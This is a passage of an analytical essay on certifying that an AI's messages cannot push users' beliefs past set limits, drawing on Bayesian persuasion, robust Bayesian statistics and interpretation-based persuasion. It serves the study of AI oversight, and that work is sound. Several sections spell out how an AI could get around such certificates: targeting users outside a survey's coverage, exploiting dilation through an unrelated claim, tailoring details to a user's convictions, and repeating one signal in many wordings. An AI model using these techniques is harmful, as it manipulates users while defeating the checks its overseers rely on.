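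The method is a binary search, which halves the range of possible priors at each step. Suppose every judge has a prior of 0.3, and the prosecutor knows only that it is below 0.5. He guesses a value and chooses the false-alarm rate that would leave a judge with that prior exactly undecided after hearing "convict". If the real judge convicts, her prior is at least as high as the guess, and if she acquits, it is lower.

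| Guess | False-alarm rate | Verdict after "convict" | Remaining range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.33 | convicts | 0.25 to 0.50 |
| 0.375 | 0.60 | acquits | 0.25 to 0.375 |
| 0.3125 | 0.45 | acquits | 0.25 to 0.3125 |
| 0.281 | 0.39 | convicts | 0.281 to 0.3125 |

After ten such verdicts, the range is 0.0005 wide. Li and Lin extend the method to many states by comparing two states at a time. Once the estimate is accurate enough, the sender switches to the best policy for the estimated prior, adjusted slightly to work for every prior close to it.

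They measure performance by regret, which is the sender's total shortfall over *T* receivers compared with a sender who knew the prior from the start. Their algorithm keeps regret to the order of log *T*, and they prove that no algorithm can do better in general. Estimating the prior from the true states of past cases would give regret of at least order √*T*.

If the receiver has only two actions, the regret falls to the order of log log *T*, which grows very slowly. The faster method uses the fact that the prosecutor loses far more convictions when the false-alarm rate is slightly too high than when it is slightly too low. He starts from a safe rate and raises it in small steps until a judge refuses to convict, then returns to the last safe rate and repeats the process with much smaller steps. He loses a limited number of convictions in each round, and each round roughly squares the error,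 so an error of 0.01 shrinks to about 0.0001. For a prior of 0.3, Li and Lin's formula limits his total regret over a million cases to about 69 convictions.

An AI that talks to millions of people could learn a prior that the verifier does not know. The verifier therefore can't assume that the AI knows too little to tailor its messages to the prior, and needs the stronger guarantee, which holds even if the AI knows the prior.

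The result depends on the strong assumptions that every receiver has the same prior, that this prior is also the true distribution of states, and that the sender knows the receivers' payoffs. If instead half the judges start at 0.2 and half at 0.4, the first to hear "convict" in the test at 0.25 might be one who starts at 0.2. She would acquit, and the search would permanently rule out priors above 0.25. The method also needs a fresh case each time, such as a new defendant or a new investment. It doesn't directly apply to one user who discusses the same claim every day, because each message changes the belief that the next test would measure. Li and Lin leave open what happens if receivers deliberately act against their immediate interests to mislead the sender.

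A verifier could adapt the method to a varied population by repeating each test with many people. If 1,000 judges hear "convict" in a test at 0.4 and 30 of them convict, then about 3 percent of judges have priors of at least 0.4, give or take one percentage point. A series of such tests would estimate the whole distribution of priors. It would be slower than a binary search, because halving the sampling error takes four times as many people. The verifier would also have to be sure the judges understood the policy.

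### Inferring priors from later beliefs

Sometimes a verifier can question people only after they have heard a message. Their posteriors alone don't identify their priors, because a sceptic who heard strong evidence can end up with the same belief as a more trusting person who heard weak evidence. If a signal leaves some people at 0.5 and others at 0.06, a prior they all shared could be anywhere between those values.

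Libgober (2025), in *Identifying Wisdom (of the Crowd)*, shows that asking people what they think others believe can resolve the ambiguity. Suppose everyone has a prior of 0.2 and receives a separate signal that is right 80 percent of the time, and the verifier knows neither the prior nor the signal's accuracy.

- People with a favourable signal are now at 0.5. They give another person a 50 percent chance of having received a favourable signal too.
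- People with an unfavourable signal are at 0.06. They give another person a 24 percent chance of having received a favourable one.

A straight line through these two points reaches 80 percent at a belief of 1 and 20 percent at a belief of 0. These are the probabilities of a favourable signal when the proposition is true and when it is false, so a favourable signal has a likelihood ratio of 4. Someone who reached even odds after that signal must have started at odds of 1 to 4, a prior of 0.2. Libgober's general method uses a linear regression to recover the signals and an equation from linear algebra to recover the prior. It requires at least as many signals as states.

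The method requires everyone to share one prior. *The Wisdom of the Crowd and Higher-Order Beliefs* notes that a related method by Prelec and McCoy has the same requirement. The method would therefore return a single prior, but a verifier needs a set because people's priors differ. An earlier version, Libgober (2021), recovers one person's prior from her posterior and her answers to hypothetical questions about her beliefs. This could be done for each person, but only if people can answer such questions consistently.

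### What persuasion experiments measure

Experiments on AI persuasion usually record people's views before and after a conversation, so they look like an obvious source of priors. In the Google DeepMind study by Akbulut and colleagues, 10,101 participants from the UK, the US and India marked their view on a scale from 0 to 100. They then either read a set of one-sided cards or had at least five exchanges with Gemini 3 Pro, and marked their view again. The researchers told the model to argue for one side and, in one condition, to use manipulative tactics. The table gives the share of people who switched to the side the cards or the model supported, among those who began on the other side.

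| Topic | Cards | AI | AI told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

These figures count how many people crossed the midpoint, so a move from 49 to 51 counts the same as one from 5 to 95. The answers also aren't probabilities, because people in the finance studies divided imaginary money between a safe fund and a risky one, and people in the health studies stated a preference between two supplements. Putting 60 percent of the money in the safe fund is not the same as saying that something is 60 percent likely.

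Responses also varied by country. Of 24 comparisons between India and either the UK or the US, 22 showed a significant difference in outcomes. A set of priors from one country may therefore not cover the priors of people in another.

Moore and colleagues recorded beliefs in more detail. In 255 conversations, mostly with GPT-5 and mostly four turns long, people rated their agreement with a claim at the start, after each of the model's messages and at the end. They sorted 84 of the participants into two groups by how their answers changed. The 44 people in one group ended an average of 4 points closer to the model's side. The other 40 ended an average of 44 points closer, after moving a long way early on and then partly back. The average over both groups is about 23 points, which is far from the average of either group.

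The same experiment suggests that knowing the prior would not be enough to predict the posterior. In one part, 76 people also rated several beliefs related to the claim. Moore and colleagues matched people whose starting answers fell in the same band (below 35, 35 to 65, or above 65). Matched people still differed by about 15 points on average in a combined measure of their final beliefs and belief changes, though some of that difference could come from the width of the bands.

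Larger trials have mainly tested what makes an AI persuasive. Akbulut and colleagues report that Hackenburg and colleagues found the factual richness of a model's answers mattered more than its size or personalisation. In experiments in the US, Canada and Poland, Lin and colleagues also found that models persuaded voters by presenting relevant facts and evidence. The evidence on personalisation is mixed, since Matz and colleagues found that messages tailored to a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive. None of these studies directly tests tailoring to a user's prior, so it remains unclear how much an AI would gain in practice from knowing it.

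None of these experiments yields a set of priors that a verifier could put in a certificate. A randomised trial can estimate an average effect without describing how starting beliefs are distributed, because random assignment makes the groups comparable, but a verifier needs that distribution, especially its extremes. Moore and colleagues have published their data, so anyone can examine the starting answers, but these measure agreement with mostly subjective claims among Americans recruited online. A usable survey would ask a random sample of the AI's users how probable they think a specific proposition is, shortly before they discuss it with the AI.

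### Guarantees for a share of the population

Even a good survey can't show that nobody has a prior above some limit. It can support a weaker guarantee that covers, say, 99 percent of users. Suppose the verifier takes a random sample of *n* users and uses the highest prior in the sample as the limit. The probability that more than a share *s* of all users exceed that limit is at most

(1 − *s*)ⁿ

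With 299 people and *s* = 1 percent, this is just under 5 percent. The verifier can therefore claim with 95 percent confidence that the limit covers at least 99 percent of users. The formula needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution.

| Sample size | Share of users who may exceed the limit | Out of a million users |
|---|---|---|
| 255 | 1.2% | 12,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 10,101 | 0.03% | 300 |

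A larger sample leaves fewer people outside the guarantee, but it is also more likely to include someone who is certain of the proposition. The highest prior would then be 1, which gives no useful ceiling. The verifier can avoid this by ignoring a few of the highest answers. In a sample of 1,000, the fifth-highest prior still covers 99 percent of users with 95 percent confidence.

If that prior is 0.3 and no message has a likelihood ratio above 4, the verifier can certify that at least 99 percent of users will end at or below 0.63.

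This calculation covers only the error from random sampling. If 40 percent of the people in the sample refuse to answer, all of them might have priors above the limit, and the guarantee would then cover only about 59 percent of users. The limit will also be too low if people with extreme beliefs understate them in their answers.

The 1 percent of users outside the guarantee can also matter more than their number suggests. An AI that learns who they are could concentrate its efforts on them without violating the certificate. They might also account for far more than 1 percent of conversations about the topic. And when a verifier certifies 100 propositions separately, each guarantee may leave out a different 1 percent of users, so in the worst case every user is unprotected on one proposition.

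Priors also change after the survey. With a ratio limit of 4, the AI can multiply a person's odds by at most 4 in each conversation, so someone who starts at 0.3 can reach 0.63. If a news story triples everyone's odds before the conversation, that person starts at 0.56 and can reach 0.84. The AI's own messages also shift priors, so someone who reaches 0.63 in one conversation can reach 0.87 in the next.

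Repeating the survey would keep the set of priors accurate, but it could hide the AI's influence. A verifier who recalculated the ceiling from each new survey would raise it as beliefs rose, and could approve every step of an increase from 0.3 to 0.87. To limit the total influence, the verifier has to keep measuring change from the beliefs people held before they first used the AI.

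## How wide sets empty the guarantee

Adding another user's prior to the set may raise the set's upper end. When it does, the verifier must accept a higher ceiling on the posterior or restrict the AI to weaker messages. If the set is wide enough, no useful ceiling holds, and some tests can't detect influence at all.

### The price of a wider set

Let *b* be the highest prior in the set, *t* the ceiling, and *L* the largest likelihood ratio that any message has in the proposition's favour. The ceiling holds if

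*L* × *b*/(1 − *b*) ≤ *t*/(1 − *t*)

Solving for *b* gives the highest prior that the set may contain:

*t* ÷ [*t* + *L*(1 − *t*)]

| Ceiling | *L* = 2 | *L* = 4 | *L* = 10 | *L* = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.23 | 0.03 |
| 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.47 | 0.08 |

For a yes-or-no proposition the limit is exact, because the AI's strongest message will push anyone who starts above the limit past the ceiling. The lower end of the set doesn't matter. The database flag in the medicines example has a ratio of 200, so under a ceiling of 0.5 a verifier could approve it only if no user started above about half a percent. Ratios multiply over a conversation, so *L* has to cover all of its messages together.

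If the highest prior equals the ceiling, the largest permissible ratio is 1, so the AI can't send anything that favours the proposition.

### When the set admits every prior

A verifier who wants to assume nothing about people might include every prior strictly between 0 and 1. No policy can then meet any ceiling below 1, because some receiver's prior is already above it.

The verifier might decide that this is unfair to the AI and instead compare the range of beliefs before and after a message. Almost every policy passes this test. Suppose a message has a likelihood ratio of 100. A receiver who started at 0.1 ends at 0.92, but another who started at 0.0011 now holds the belief 0.1. Every number between 0 and 1 is still some receiver's belief, so the range is unchanged. Only conclusive proof changes it, and proof that the proposition is true doesn't change its upper end.

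Trimming the set slightly makes little difference. If priors run from 0.001 to 0.999, a message with a likelihood ratio of 4 moves the top of the range to 0.99975 and the bottom to 0.004, though the same message moves a person with a prior of 1/3 to 2/3.

The test fails because it compares the set of priors with the set of posteriors, although each person moves from their own prior. Comparing each prior with its own posterior restores the earlier bound on shifts, which for *L* = 4 is 1/3 however wide the set is.

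### Belief inertia

Philosophers call it "belief inertia" when evidence cannot narrow a range of probabilities. Vallinder, in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, takes the standard example from James Joyce and notes that Peter Walley discussed the difficulty in his 1991 book. Someone knows nothing about a coin's bias, so their credal set contains every prior over the possible biases. The probability of heads on the next flip can be anything between 0 and 1. They then see 500 heads in 1,000 flips. The probability that each prior gives to heads moves towards one half, but the range still runs from 0 to 1, because for every value in between, some prior responds so weakly to the flips that its probability ends there.

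The implication for a verifier depends on what the set represents. If it represents the verifier's ignorance of a person's precise prior, the person learns from the flips as usual, and only the verifier's description of their beliefs stays the same. If it represents the person's own imprecise belief, the model implies that 1,000 flips have taught them nothing definite about the next one.

Joyce accepts this and holds that someone who knows nothing about the bias also has no settled view about how the flips should change their mind. Vallinder replies that the problem extends far beyond coins. If a rational person's set must include every prior compatible with their evidence, their belief in any proposition stays as imprecise as possible until the evidence logically settles it. They can still make a few comparisons, such as judging four heads in a row more likely than five, but they lose many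 other sensible ones. Vallinder cites Rinard (2013) on these lost comparisons.

Vallinder proves that excluding extreme starting points is not enough to fix this. Suppose everyone starts with a probability of heads between 0.1 and 0.9. One of them starts at 0.85 and holds that belief as firmly as if they had already seen 6,000 flips, of which 5,100 were heads. After 500 heads in 1,000 new flips, this person's probability is 5,600/7,000 = 0.80. For any value between 0.1 and 0.9, a similar construction gives a person who ends there, so the range never becomes narrower than at the start.

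Vallinder suggests that learning would be possible if the set limited the ratio of imagined heads to imagined tails. But this only limits where people start, so a firm enough believer could keep any starting value the ratio allows. Limiting firmness does allow learning. If no belief is firmer than 100 earlier flips would justify, the range after the 1,000 new flips is 0.45 to 0.55. A verifier would need evidence for such a limit, and a survey that asks only for a probability doesn't measure firmness.

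Other repairs change how the set updates. One discards any prior that gave the evidence too low a probability. Vallinder objects that the result can depend on the order of the evidence and that the set can end up empty. A verifier also has reason to reject this rule, because the certificate should protect even users who find a message very surprising. Another repair gives the priors weights that change with the evidence, as in Halpern and Leung's rule. The person would become more confident in some parts of the range, but its ends would stay fixed, so this supports a claim about most receivers but not a worst-case bound.

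Vallinder concludes that people who use credal sets should probably either add such structure or accept that the choice of set is partly subjective. Bradley (2022) argues in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist* that a large class of imprecise beliefs doesn't suffer from inertia. Both positions allow useful sets, as long as someone can justify excluding the troublesome priors.

### Dilation: when a message about something else moves the belief

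A set can also be too wide in a direction the verifier never examined. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin out of sight, and let X be the claim that it landed heads. Everyone gives X a probability of 0.5. Let Y be an unrelated claim that people disagree about, such as that a local dam is unsafe, and let *q* be a receiver's probability for Y. The AI truthfully reports whether X and Y have the same truth value.

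The report "agree" rules out the two states in which only one claim is true. That leaves

posterior of X = 0.5*q* ÷ [0.5*q* + 0.5(1 − *q*)] = *q*

After "differ", the posterior is 1 − *q*. If users' values of *q* run from 0.1 to 0.9, either report moves their beliefs about the coin from exactly 0.5 to anywhere between 0.1 and 0.9.

Seidenfeld and Wasserman (1993), in *Dilation for Sets of Probabilities*, call this effect dilation. It occurs when the new range strictly contains the old one for every possible message. *Higher Order Imprecise Probabilities and Statistical Testing* (2021) gives a version with two coins, in which the probability that they match widens from exactly 1/2 to the full interval [0, 1].

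In a population, dilation makes people who agreed about the coin disagree about it, because each has applied their opinion of the dam to the coin, but no one's belief becomes vaguer. Someone whose own belief about the dam is imprecise, however, loses a precise belief about the coin, and can foresee this before hearing the report. Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994), in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference*, point out that this conflicts with the familiar Bayesian result that free information is worth having before a decision.

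A certificate based only on priors about X would miss all of this. The verifier surveys users about the coin and finds them unanimous, so there seems to be no uncertainty about priors. If the verifier then models a typical user as undecided about the dam, "agree" is equally likely after heads and after tails, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and the certificate predicts no change. But for a user who is 90 percent sure the dam is unsafe, the true ratio is 9.

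An AI that states only truths could exploit the gap. If the coin landed tails, the AI could find a false claim that the user is 90 percent sure of and report that the coin landed heads if and only if the claim is true. The user would then be 90 percent sure of heads, unless they knew how the AI had chosen the claim.

To prevent this, a limit on likelihood ratios has to cover the full state, here all four combinations of X and Y. "Agree" is certain in two of them and impossible in the other two, so it violates any finite limit. If a separate program reversed the report 20 percent of the time, the ratio between any two combinations would be at most 4. Everyone's belief in X would then stay between 0.2 and 0.8, whatever they thought of the dam.

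The narrower certificate can be wrong even without dilation in the strict sense. If every user's *q* lay between 0.6 and 0.9, "agree" would move beliefs about X to between 0.6 and 0.9, and "differ" would move them to between 0.1 and 0.4. Neither range contains 0.5, so this isn't dilation, but the certificate would still have predicted no change.

Whether a set dilates depends on its shape as well as its width. If the base prior gives each of the four combinations a probability of 1/4, a contamination class with η = 0.1 puts the probability of X between 0.45 and 0.55 before a report, and between 0.41 and 0.59 after either report. A density-ratio class with *k* = 1.2 starts with almost the same range for X and keeps it after either report. No density-ratio class with a single *k* can dilate strictly, because its highest odds are always *k*² times its lowest, and a range of odds can't strictly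 contain another with the same ratio.

More evidence does not reliably prevent dilation. *Divisive conditioning* (1997) shows that dilation can appear in some robust Bayesian models even in the limit of unlimited data. *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (2017) explains that dilation also depends on the updating rule.

### The brittleness theorems

*On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference* (Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan, 2013) contains the most drastic results about wide sets. The paper is about statistical analysis, not persuasion. An analyst wants to estimate some feature of an unknown distribution, such as its mean, from measurements between 0 and 1. The analyst has a prior over possible distributions, sees the measurements to a finite precision and updates. In persuasion terms, the distribution is the state of the world and the measurements are the message.

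Owhadi and colleagues prove that the posterior range can be as wide as possible for two kinds of class:

- **Classes that fix finitely many moments.** The priors agree about the first few moments of the unknown distribution. If the measurements are precise enough, the posterior estimate of the mean can still be anything from 0 to 1, however many moments the class fixes and however many measurements the analyst has.
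- **Small neighbourhoods of a model.** The priors stay within a chosen distance of a standard model, in total variation or in the Prokhorov metric, which also treats small displacements of the measurements as small differences. However short that distance is, precise enough measurements let the posterior estimate take any value that the original model considered possible.

The theorems apply to other features of the distribution as well as the mean, and they require very precise measurements. For a class that fixes only the mean, with a prior estimate of 0.5, a formula in the paper guarantees that the highest posterior estimate exceeds 0.9 once a measurement is accurate to about one part in a million. If the class fixes three moments, the required accuracy is about 2.5 parts in 10¹⁵.

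Coarse data don't cause this problem. In the paper's example, a bag holds 101 fair coins and one that always lands heads. If a coin drawn at random lands heads ten times in a row, the probability that it is the always-heads coin is 0.91. An analyst who slightly miscounts the coins and treats slightly unbalanced coins as fair still gets about 0.91.

Wallstrom and Higdon (2013) illustrate the mechanism in *Is Bayesian inference "brittle"?* with four measurements, 0.15, 0.20, 0.28 and 0.40, drawn from a distribution with a mean of 0.30. A standard model gives a posterior estimate of 0.26. They then alter every distribution in the model whose mean is below 0.99 so that it gives zero probability to a tiny interval around each measurement. The intervals can be so narrow that each distribution barely changes in total variation. But the data now rule out every altered distribution, and the estimate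 jumps to nearly 1. The remaining distributions fit the data terribly. With a mean of 0.99, the chance of four measurements at or below 0.40 is about 10⁻³⁸.

A class avoids brittleness if it limits how much the probability of the data can vary between states. In *Brittleness of Bayesian Inference Under Finite Information in a Continuous World* (Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan, 2013), an analyst estimates the probability that a measurement is at least 0.75, knowing only that the prior expectation of the measurement is 0.375. The highest prior estimate is 0.5, and with no further restriction the highest posterior estimate is 1. If every distribution must instead give the observed data a probability within a factor α of some reference value, the highest posterior estimate is 0.8 for α = 2 and 0.99 for α = 10.

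These figures follow from the odds rule. If two probabilities each lie within a factor α of the same value, their ratio is at most α². So α = 2 gives *L* = 4, which can raise a prior from 0.5 to 0.8. When α is 1, every distribution gives the data the same probability, and the analyst learns nothing. Owhadi and colleagues conclude that learning and robustness work against each other. For an AI, this means that a message can inform people only if it can change their beliefs.

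Density-ratio classes avoid this problem for a different reason. Replacing a model's distributions with notched versions moves the analyst's prior probability onto distributions that the original prior ruled out. The notched versions are close to the originals in total variation, but a density-ratio class excludes the resulting prior because the class only reweights states that the base prior already allows. The drawback, as in the pump example, is that the class leaves out anyone who takes seriously a possibility that the base prior excludes.

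### Do the worst priors matter?

Wallstrom and Higdon accept the theorems but doubt that we can learn much about real analyses from them. Nobody could know where to cut the notches before seeing the data, and no statistician would accept a model whose notches were cut afterwards. The class is so large that, for every possible dataset, it already contains a model adapted to that dataset.

Evans, in *Review (MR3407720) for Mathematical Reviews*, makes a similar complaint about a companion paper by Owhadi and Scovel. If a class of priors is large enough, it includes priors that are already extreme, so wide posterior ranges are uninformative. Evans also argues that every real measurement has finite precision, so a paradox that disappears in finite problems reflects an overly general mathematical model. He advises checking whether the data conflict with the prior, since estimates are most sensitive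 to the prior when there is a conflict.

Owhadi and colleagues answer that the worst priors in robust Bayesian analysis always depend on the data, so this objection would dismiss the whole field. They also argue that the troublesome priors aren't isolated, because the directions of instability become more numerous as data accumulate. Commenting on Owhadi and Scovel (2015), in *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference*, the statistician Christian Hennig suggested that Bayesians could avoid priors that look silly. Owhadi and Scovel replied that, under a related notion of robustness, a smooth, ordinary-looking prior can also fail if the true distribution lies outside the model.

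Owhadi and Scovel have only weak evidence that brittleness causes trouble in practice. In the discussion of *When Bayesian Inference Shatters* (Owhadi and Scovel, 2013), Owhadi says he heard that five or six analyses of the Deepwater Horizon oil spill gave ranges for the total leak that did not overlap, but he adds that the sources are anecdotal.

The critics have the better case in ordinary statistics, since a class of priors should contain only beliefs that somebody might hold. Their argument is weaker when the data come from an AI, because an AI that knows a user's beliefs can choose messages to match them, whereas ordinary measurements aren't selected to match an analyst's prior. A user may have the equivalent of a notch, such as a conviction that one particular detail would never appear in an honest account. An AI tailoring its messages could include that detail every time, even though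 a random message would probably never mention it.

A long free-text reply also resembles a very precise measurement, because its exact wording is improbable in every state. Nobody has proved a brittleness theorem for conversations, but a verifier who relies on total variation between models of the text has no protection against the same mechanism.

### What each remedy assumes

The verifier can narrow the set and state whom it covers. Suppose a survey finds that 90 percent of users have priors of at most 0.2, 99 percent of at most 0.3, and 99.9 percent of at most 0.6. With a ceiling of 0.75, the trade-off is:

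| Share of users covered | Highest prior | Largest likelihood ratio allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.2 | 12 |
| 99% | 0.3 | 7 |
| 99.9% | 0.6 | 2 |
| Everyone | could exceed 0.75 | none |

Protecting the last 0.9% of users removes most of the AI's ability to inform the rest. Using a narrower set means assuming that the survey is still accurate and that the AI will not concentrate on the people the set leaves out.

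Another way to narrow the set is to exclude implausible shapes. Wang and colleagues describe a method by Rinderknecht and colleagues that does this for a single quantity. An expert gives a range for each of several quantiles, and the analyst chooses families of curves that rule out unreasonable shapes. The analyst then finds the smallest density-ratio class that respects the expert's ranges. The resulting guarantee protects receivers only if their beliefs have the shapes the analyst allowed.

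Certifying fewer propositions also helps. Wang and colleagues warn that combining separate density-ratio classes for many unknowns gives very conservative results. Suppose the verifier allows a factor of 2 for each proposition, and the base posterior for one of them is 0.5. If the verifier considers that proposition alone, its highest posterior is 0.67. Multiplying the bounds for three propositions raises this to 0.89, and multiplying them for ten raises it to 0.999, because the combined class includes priors that apply the whole factor of 1,024 to a single proposition. A verifier who leaves propositions out assumes that no message connects them to the ones that remain, but a message can easily do so, as the example of the coin and the dam shows.

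Limits on messages work even for the widest sets, but they can cap only how far beliefs shift, and the verifier must know each message's probability in every full state. Restricting the AI to a few fixed verdicts would make these probabilities easier to know and would remove the fine detail that brittleness depends on. Owhadi and Scovel note that coarser data restore robustness in their setting but reduce how closely the analyst can approach the truth. A verifier who considers only the verdicts assumes that people don't react to anything else in the reply, such as its tone or timing. Any limit on likelihood ratios also depends on the receiver assigning the messages the same probabilities as the verifier.

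## Receivers whose reading of messages is unknown or not Bayesian

Suppose an AI writes a favourable review of every fund, good or bad. Its reviews carry no information, so their likelihood ratio is 1, and a verifier who knows the policy would certify that they move nobody's beliefs. But a reader who mistakenly thinks the AI praises good funds three times as often as bad ones, and applies Bayes' rule correctly, will raise their probability that a fund is good from 20 to 43 percent after reading a favourable review.

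### The ratio that counts is the receiver's own

Bayes' rule uses the receiver's view of how probable the message is in each state. The ratio of these probabilities, the perceived ratio, is as hidden as the prior. It depends on what the receiver thinks of the AI's accuracy and motives, and few users have considered how often a chatbot would make the same claim if it were false.

A verifier can't recover the perceived ratio from a single posterior. Someone who ends at 0.8 may have started at 0.5 and given the message a ratio of 4, or started at 0.2 and given it a ratio of 16. A second message with the same perceived ratio as the first would move the person to 0.94 in the first case and 0.98 in the second. Measuring this second posterior distinguishes the two cases only if the verifier knows that both messages had the same perceived ratio. Someone who started at 0.2 and gave the first message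 a ratio of 16 and the second a ratio of 4, perhaps because it partly repeated the first, would also reach 0.8 and then 0.94.

Even a receiver who knows the AI's policy can misjudge the ratio. Senkov and Kerman (2025), in *Persuasion with simplistic worldviews*, describe a company that continues a project if it is at least as likely to be profitable as not. Its consultant cares only whether the project is sustainable. The company knows that 30 percent of such projects are profitable and 35 percent are sustainable, but it doesn't realise that sustainable projects are more often profitable than others. The consultant recommends every sustainable project and a third of the profitable but unsustainable ones. The recommendation's true ratio is 2.3 in favour of profit, which would be just enough to bring the company to even odds. But the company perceives a ratio of only 1.6, so it puts the probability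 of profit at 0.41 and cancels the project.

To persuade this company, the consultant has to recommend 72 percent of the profitable but unsustainable projects. The company then decides correctly 76 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent if it understood the connection. Senkov and Kerman show that this kind of mistake helps the receiver only when it makes states in which both parties want the same thing seem less likely, and that it can do harm in other cases.

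### When both factors are uncertain

Suppose the verifier has estimated the receiver's prior odds to within a factor *r* in either direction, and the perceived ratio to within a factor *k*. Posterior odds are the product of the two, so

estimated posterior odds ÷ *rk* ≤ true posterior odds ≤ estimated posterior odds × *rk*

Both limits can be reached if the person with the highest prior may also be the one who trusts the AI most. With an estimated prior of 0.2 and an estimated ratio of 4, the estimated posterior is 0.5. If *r* is 2 and *k* is 3, the true posterior could be from 0.14 to 0.86. If only the prior were uncertain, the range would be 0.33 to 0.67.

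The bound that holds for every prior needs the same correction. If receivers may overestimate a message's ratio by a factor of *k*, the verifier must replace *L* with *kL*. With *k* = 3, the largest shift rises from 0.33 to 0.55 when *L* = 4, and from zero to 0.27 for the fund reviews, where *L* = 1.

An error about the prior enters the calculation only once, but one about the ratio enters with every message, so after *n* messages the uncertainty is a factor of *rk*ⁿ in each direction. The table uses *r* = 2, *k* = 1.5 and an estimated posterior of 0.5 throughout.

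| Messages | Factor each way | Range of posteriors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.25 to 0.75 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 0.18 to 0.82 |
| 5 | 15 | 0.06 to 0.94 |
| 10 | 115 | 0.01 to 0.99 |

Errors that vary independently from message to message partly cancel, but someone who trusts the AI too much probably makes the same error every time.

People also misread a series of messages if they treat repetition as new evidence, a mistake called correlation neglect. Suppose an AI reports one signal, which is right 60 percent of the time, in ten different wordings. Together the ten messages have a likelihood ratio of 1.5, which should move a receiver's belief from 0.5 to 0.6. A receiver who counts them as ten independent signals perceives a ratio of 58 and ends at 0.98. *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (Azrieli and Das, 2025) reports that Levy and colleagues proved a sender can exploit this mistake to produce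 any distribution of final beliefs in each state of the world. To protect such receivers, a verifier has to limit how often the AI may repeat itself as well as what it reveals.

### Persuasion that supplies the interpretation

An AI can also change how someone reads facts they already know. In *Using Models to Persuade*, Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2019) study a sender who reveals no new facts but proposes an interpretation, meaning a claim about how probable the known facts were in each state. The receiver has a default interpretation and adopts the sender's if, given the receiver's prior, it makes the facts at least as probable as the default does.

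In one of their examples, an investor named Pat gives an actively managed fund a 20 percent chance of being good. Pat's default interpretation is that good funds have high returns in 75 percent of years and bad funds in 25 percent. The fund had high returns last year, which raises Pat's estimate to 43 percent. A broker would like to say that only good funds have high returns, but Pat would reject this claim because it makes last year's result less probable (20 percent) than the default does (35 percent). The broker's best option is to say that good funds always have high returns and bad funds have them in 18.75 percent of years. This interpretation matches the default's 35 percent and raises Pat's estimate to 57 percent, which is enough for Pat to invest.

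The limit follows from Bayes' rule. Under any interpretation, the posterior for a state is the prior times the probability of the facts in that state, divided by their overall probability. The probability in the numerator is at most 1, and the denominator must be at least as large as under the default. Therefore

posterior ≤ prior ÷ probability that the default gave to the facts

For Pat, this is 0.20 ÷ 0.35 = 0.57. A limit on likelihood ratios does not protect Pat, because the broker's message depends only on returns Pat already knew about. It therefore adds no evidence about the fund, and its likelihood ratio is 1.

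The cap rules nothing out when the default interpretation makes the facts no more probable than the prior probability of the conclusion being promoted. Suppose Pat instead sees one year of high returns followed by one of low returns. Under the default, this record has the same probability for good and bad funds, 0.75 × 0.25 or about 19 percent, so Pat still thinks the fund is 20 percent likely to be good. A broker could claim that good funds always show exactly this pattern and bad funds never do. That interpretation makes the record 20 percent probable, slightly more than the default does, and leaves Pat certain that the fund is good. Pat would have to be willing to consider any interpretation, which Schwartzstein and Sunderam acknowledge is unrealistic. In another of their examples, an entrepreneur has had two failures followed by three successes. An investor who by default puts the chance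 of another success at 57 percent can be persuaded to raise that to 80 percent if open only to the idea that the early failures no longer matter, and to 99 percent if open to any interpretation.

The exact details of a longer record are less probable, so more facts can make people easier to persuade. Schwartzstein and Sunderam prove that with enough ambiguous facts, a sender can produce any belief that the unambiguous facts don't rule out. Unambiguous facts make people harder to persuade and eventually rule out any given mistaken belief. Adding a rival persuader may not correct the error. Competition favours interpretations that make the facts look inevitable, and facts that look inevitable give people no reason to change their beliefs. Two opposing advisers could therefore return Pat's belief to 20 percent when the evidence supports 43.

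In *Tailored Stories*, Aina (2024) considers a sender who offers several interpretations before the facts are known. The receiver later adopts whichever fits the facts best. Suppose Bob is running in an election and voters hear two accounts of it. In one, the count is almost always right. In the other, officials would hide a victory for Bob 99 percent of the time and, if he lost, would announce a winner at random. A voter who gives Bob a 70 percent chance of being the rightful winner believes the first account if Bob is declared the winner and the second if he isn't. That voter's estimate rises to above 99 percent in the first case and to 82 percent in the second. A voter who starts at 30 percent ends below 1 percent in both cases.

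With a single interpretation, a Bayesian's posteriors would have to average to the prior for some set of probabilities of the results. Several interpretations remove that restriction, but Aina derives a weaker one. For each possible result, find the state whose probability rises by the largest factor, and take one divided by that factor. The sender can produce the whole list of posteriors if and only if these numbers add up to at least 1. If the sender wants to raise a belief from *p* to *q* whatever the result, each number is *p*/*q*. With *n* possible results, this gives

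*q* ≤ *np*

In an election with two possible results, a sender can therefore at most double a belief in both cases. With 100 possible results, the limit protects only people whose belief starts below 1 percent. The sender can also remove the limit by convincing people that another result was possible, even one that can never occur. A default interpretation restores Schwartzstein and Sunderam's cap for each result separately.

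Aina shows that the limit without a default also covers several other kinds of receiver, including Bayesians who average over the interpretations they have heard. The cap with a default can fail for such Bayesians. *Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs* (2026) contrasts receivers who adopt the best-fitting interpretation with Bayesians who weight each one by how well it fits. If Pat adopts the best-fitting interpretation, the broker's claim that only good funds have high returns has no effect, because the default fits better. If Pat instead averages, and initially gives the two equal weight, the broker's claim gets a weight of 0.20 ÷ (0.20 + 0.35) = 0.36 and Pat ends at 64 percent, above the cap of 57.

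Some experimental evidence suggests that people judge interpretations by how well they fit the data. *Causal Persuasion* cites Ambuehl and Thysen, whose participants were good at discarding causal models that contradicted the data. Aina reports that in a financial advice experiment by Barron and Fries, stories that fitted the data better were more persuasive, and advisers with a conflict of interest misled investors. A verifier would still need to know the person's prior and default interpretation to use the cap.

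### Receivers who do not follow Bayes' rule

Even someone who reads a message correctly may not update by Bayes' rule. A common alternative, due to the economist David Grether, gives separate weights to the prior and the message:

posterior odds = (prior odds)^α × (likelihood ratio)^β

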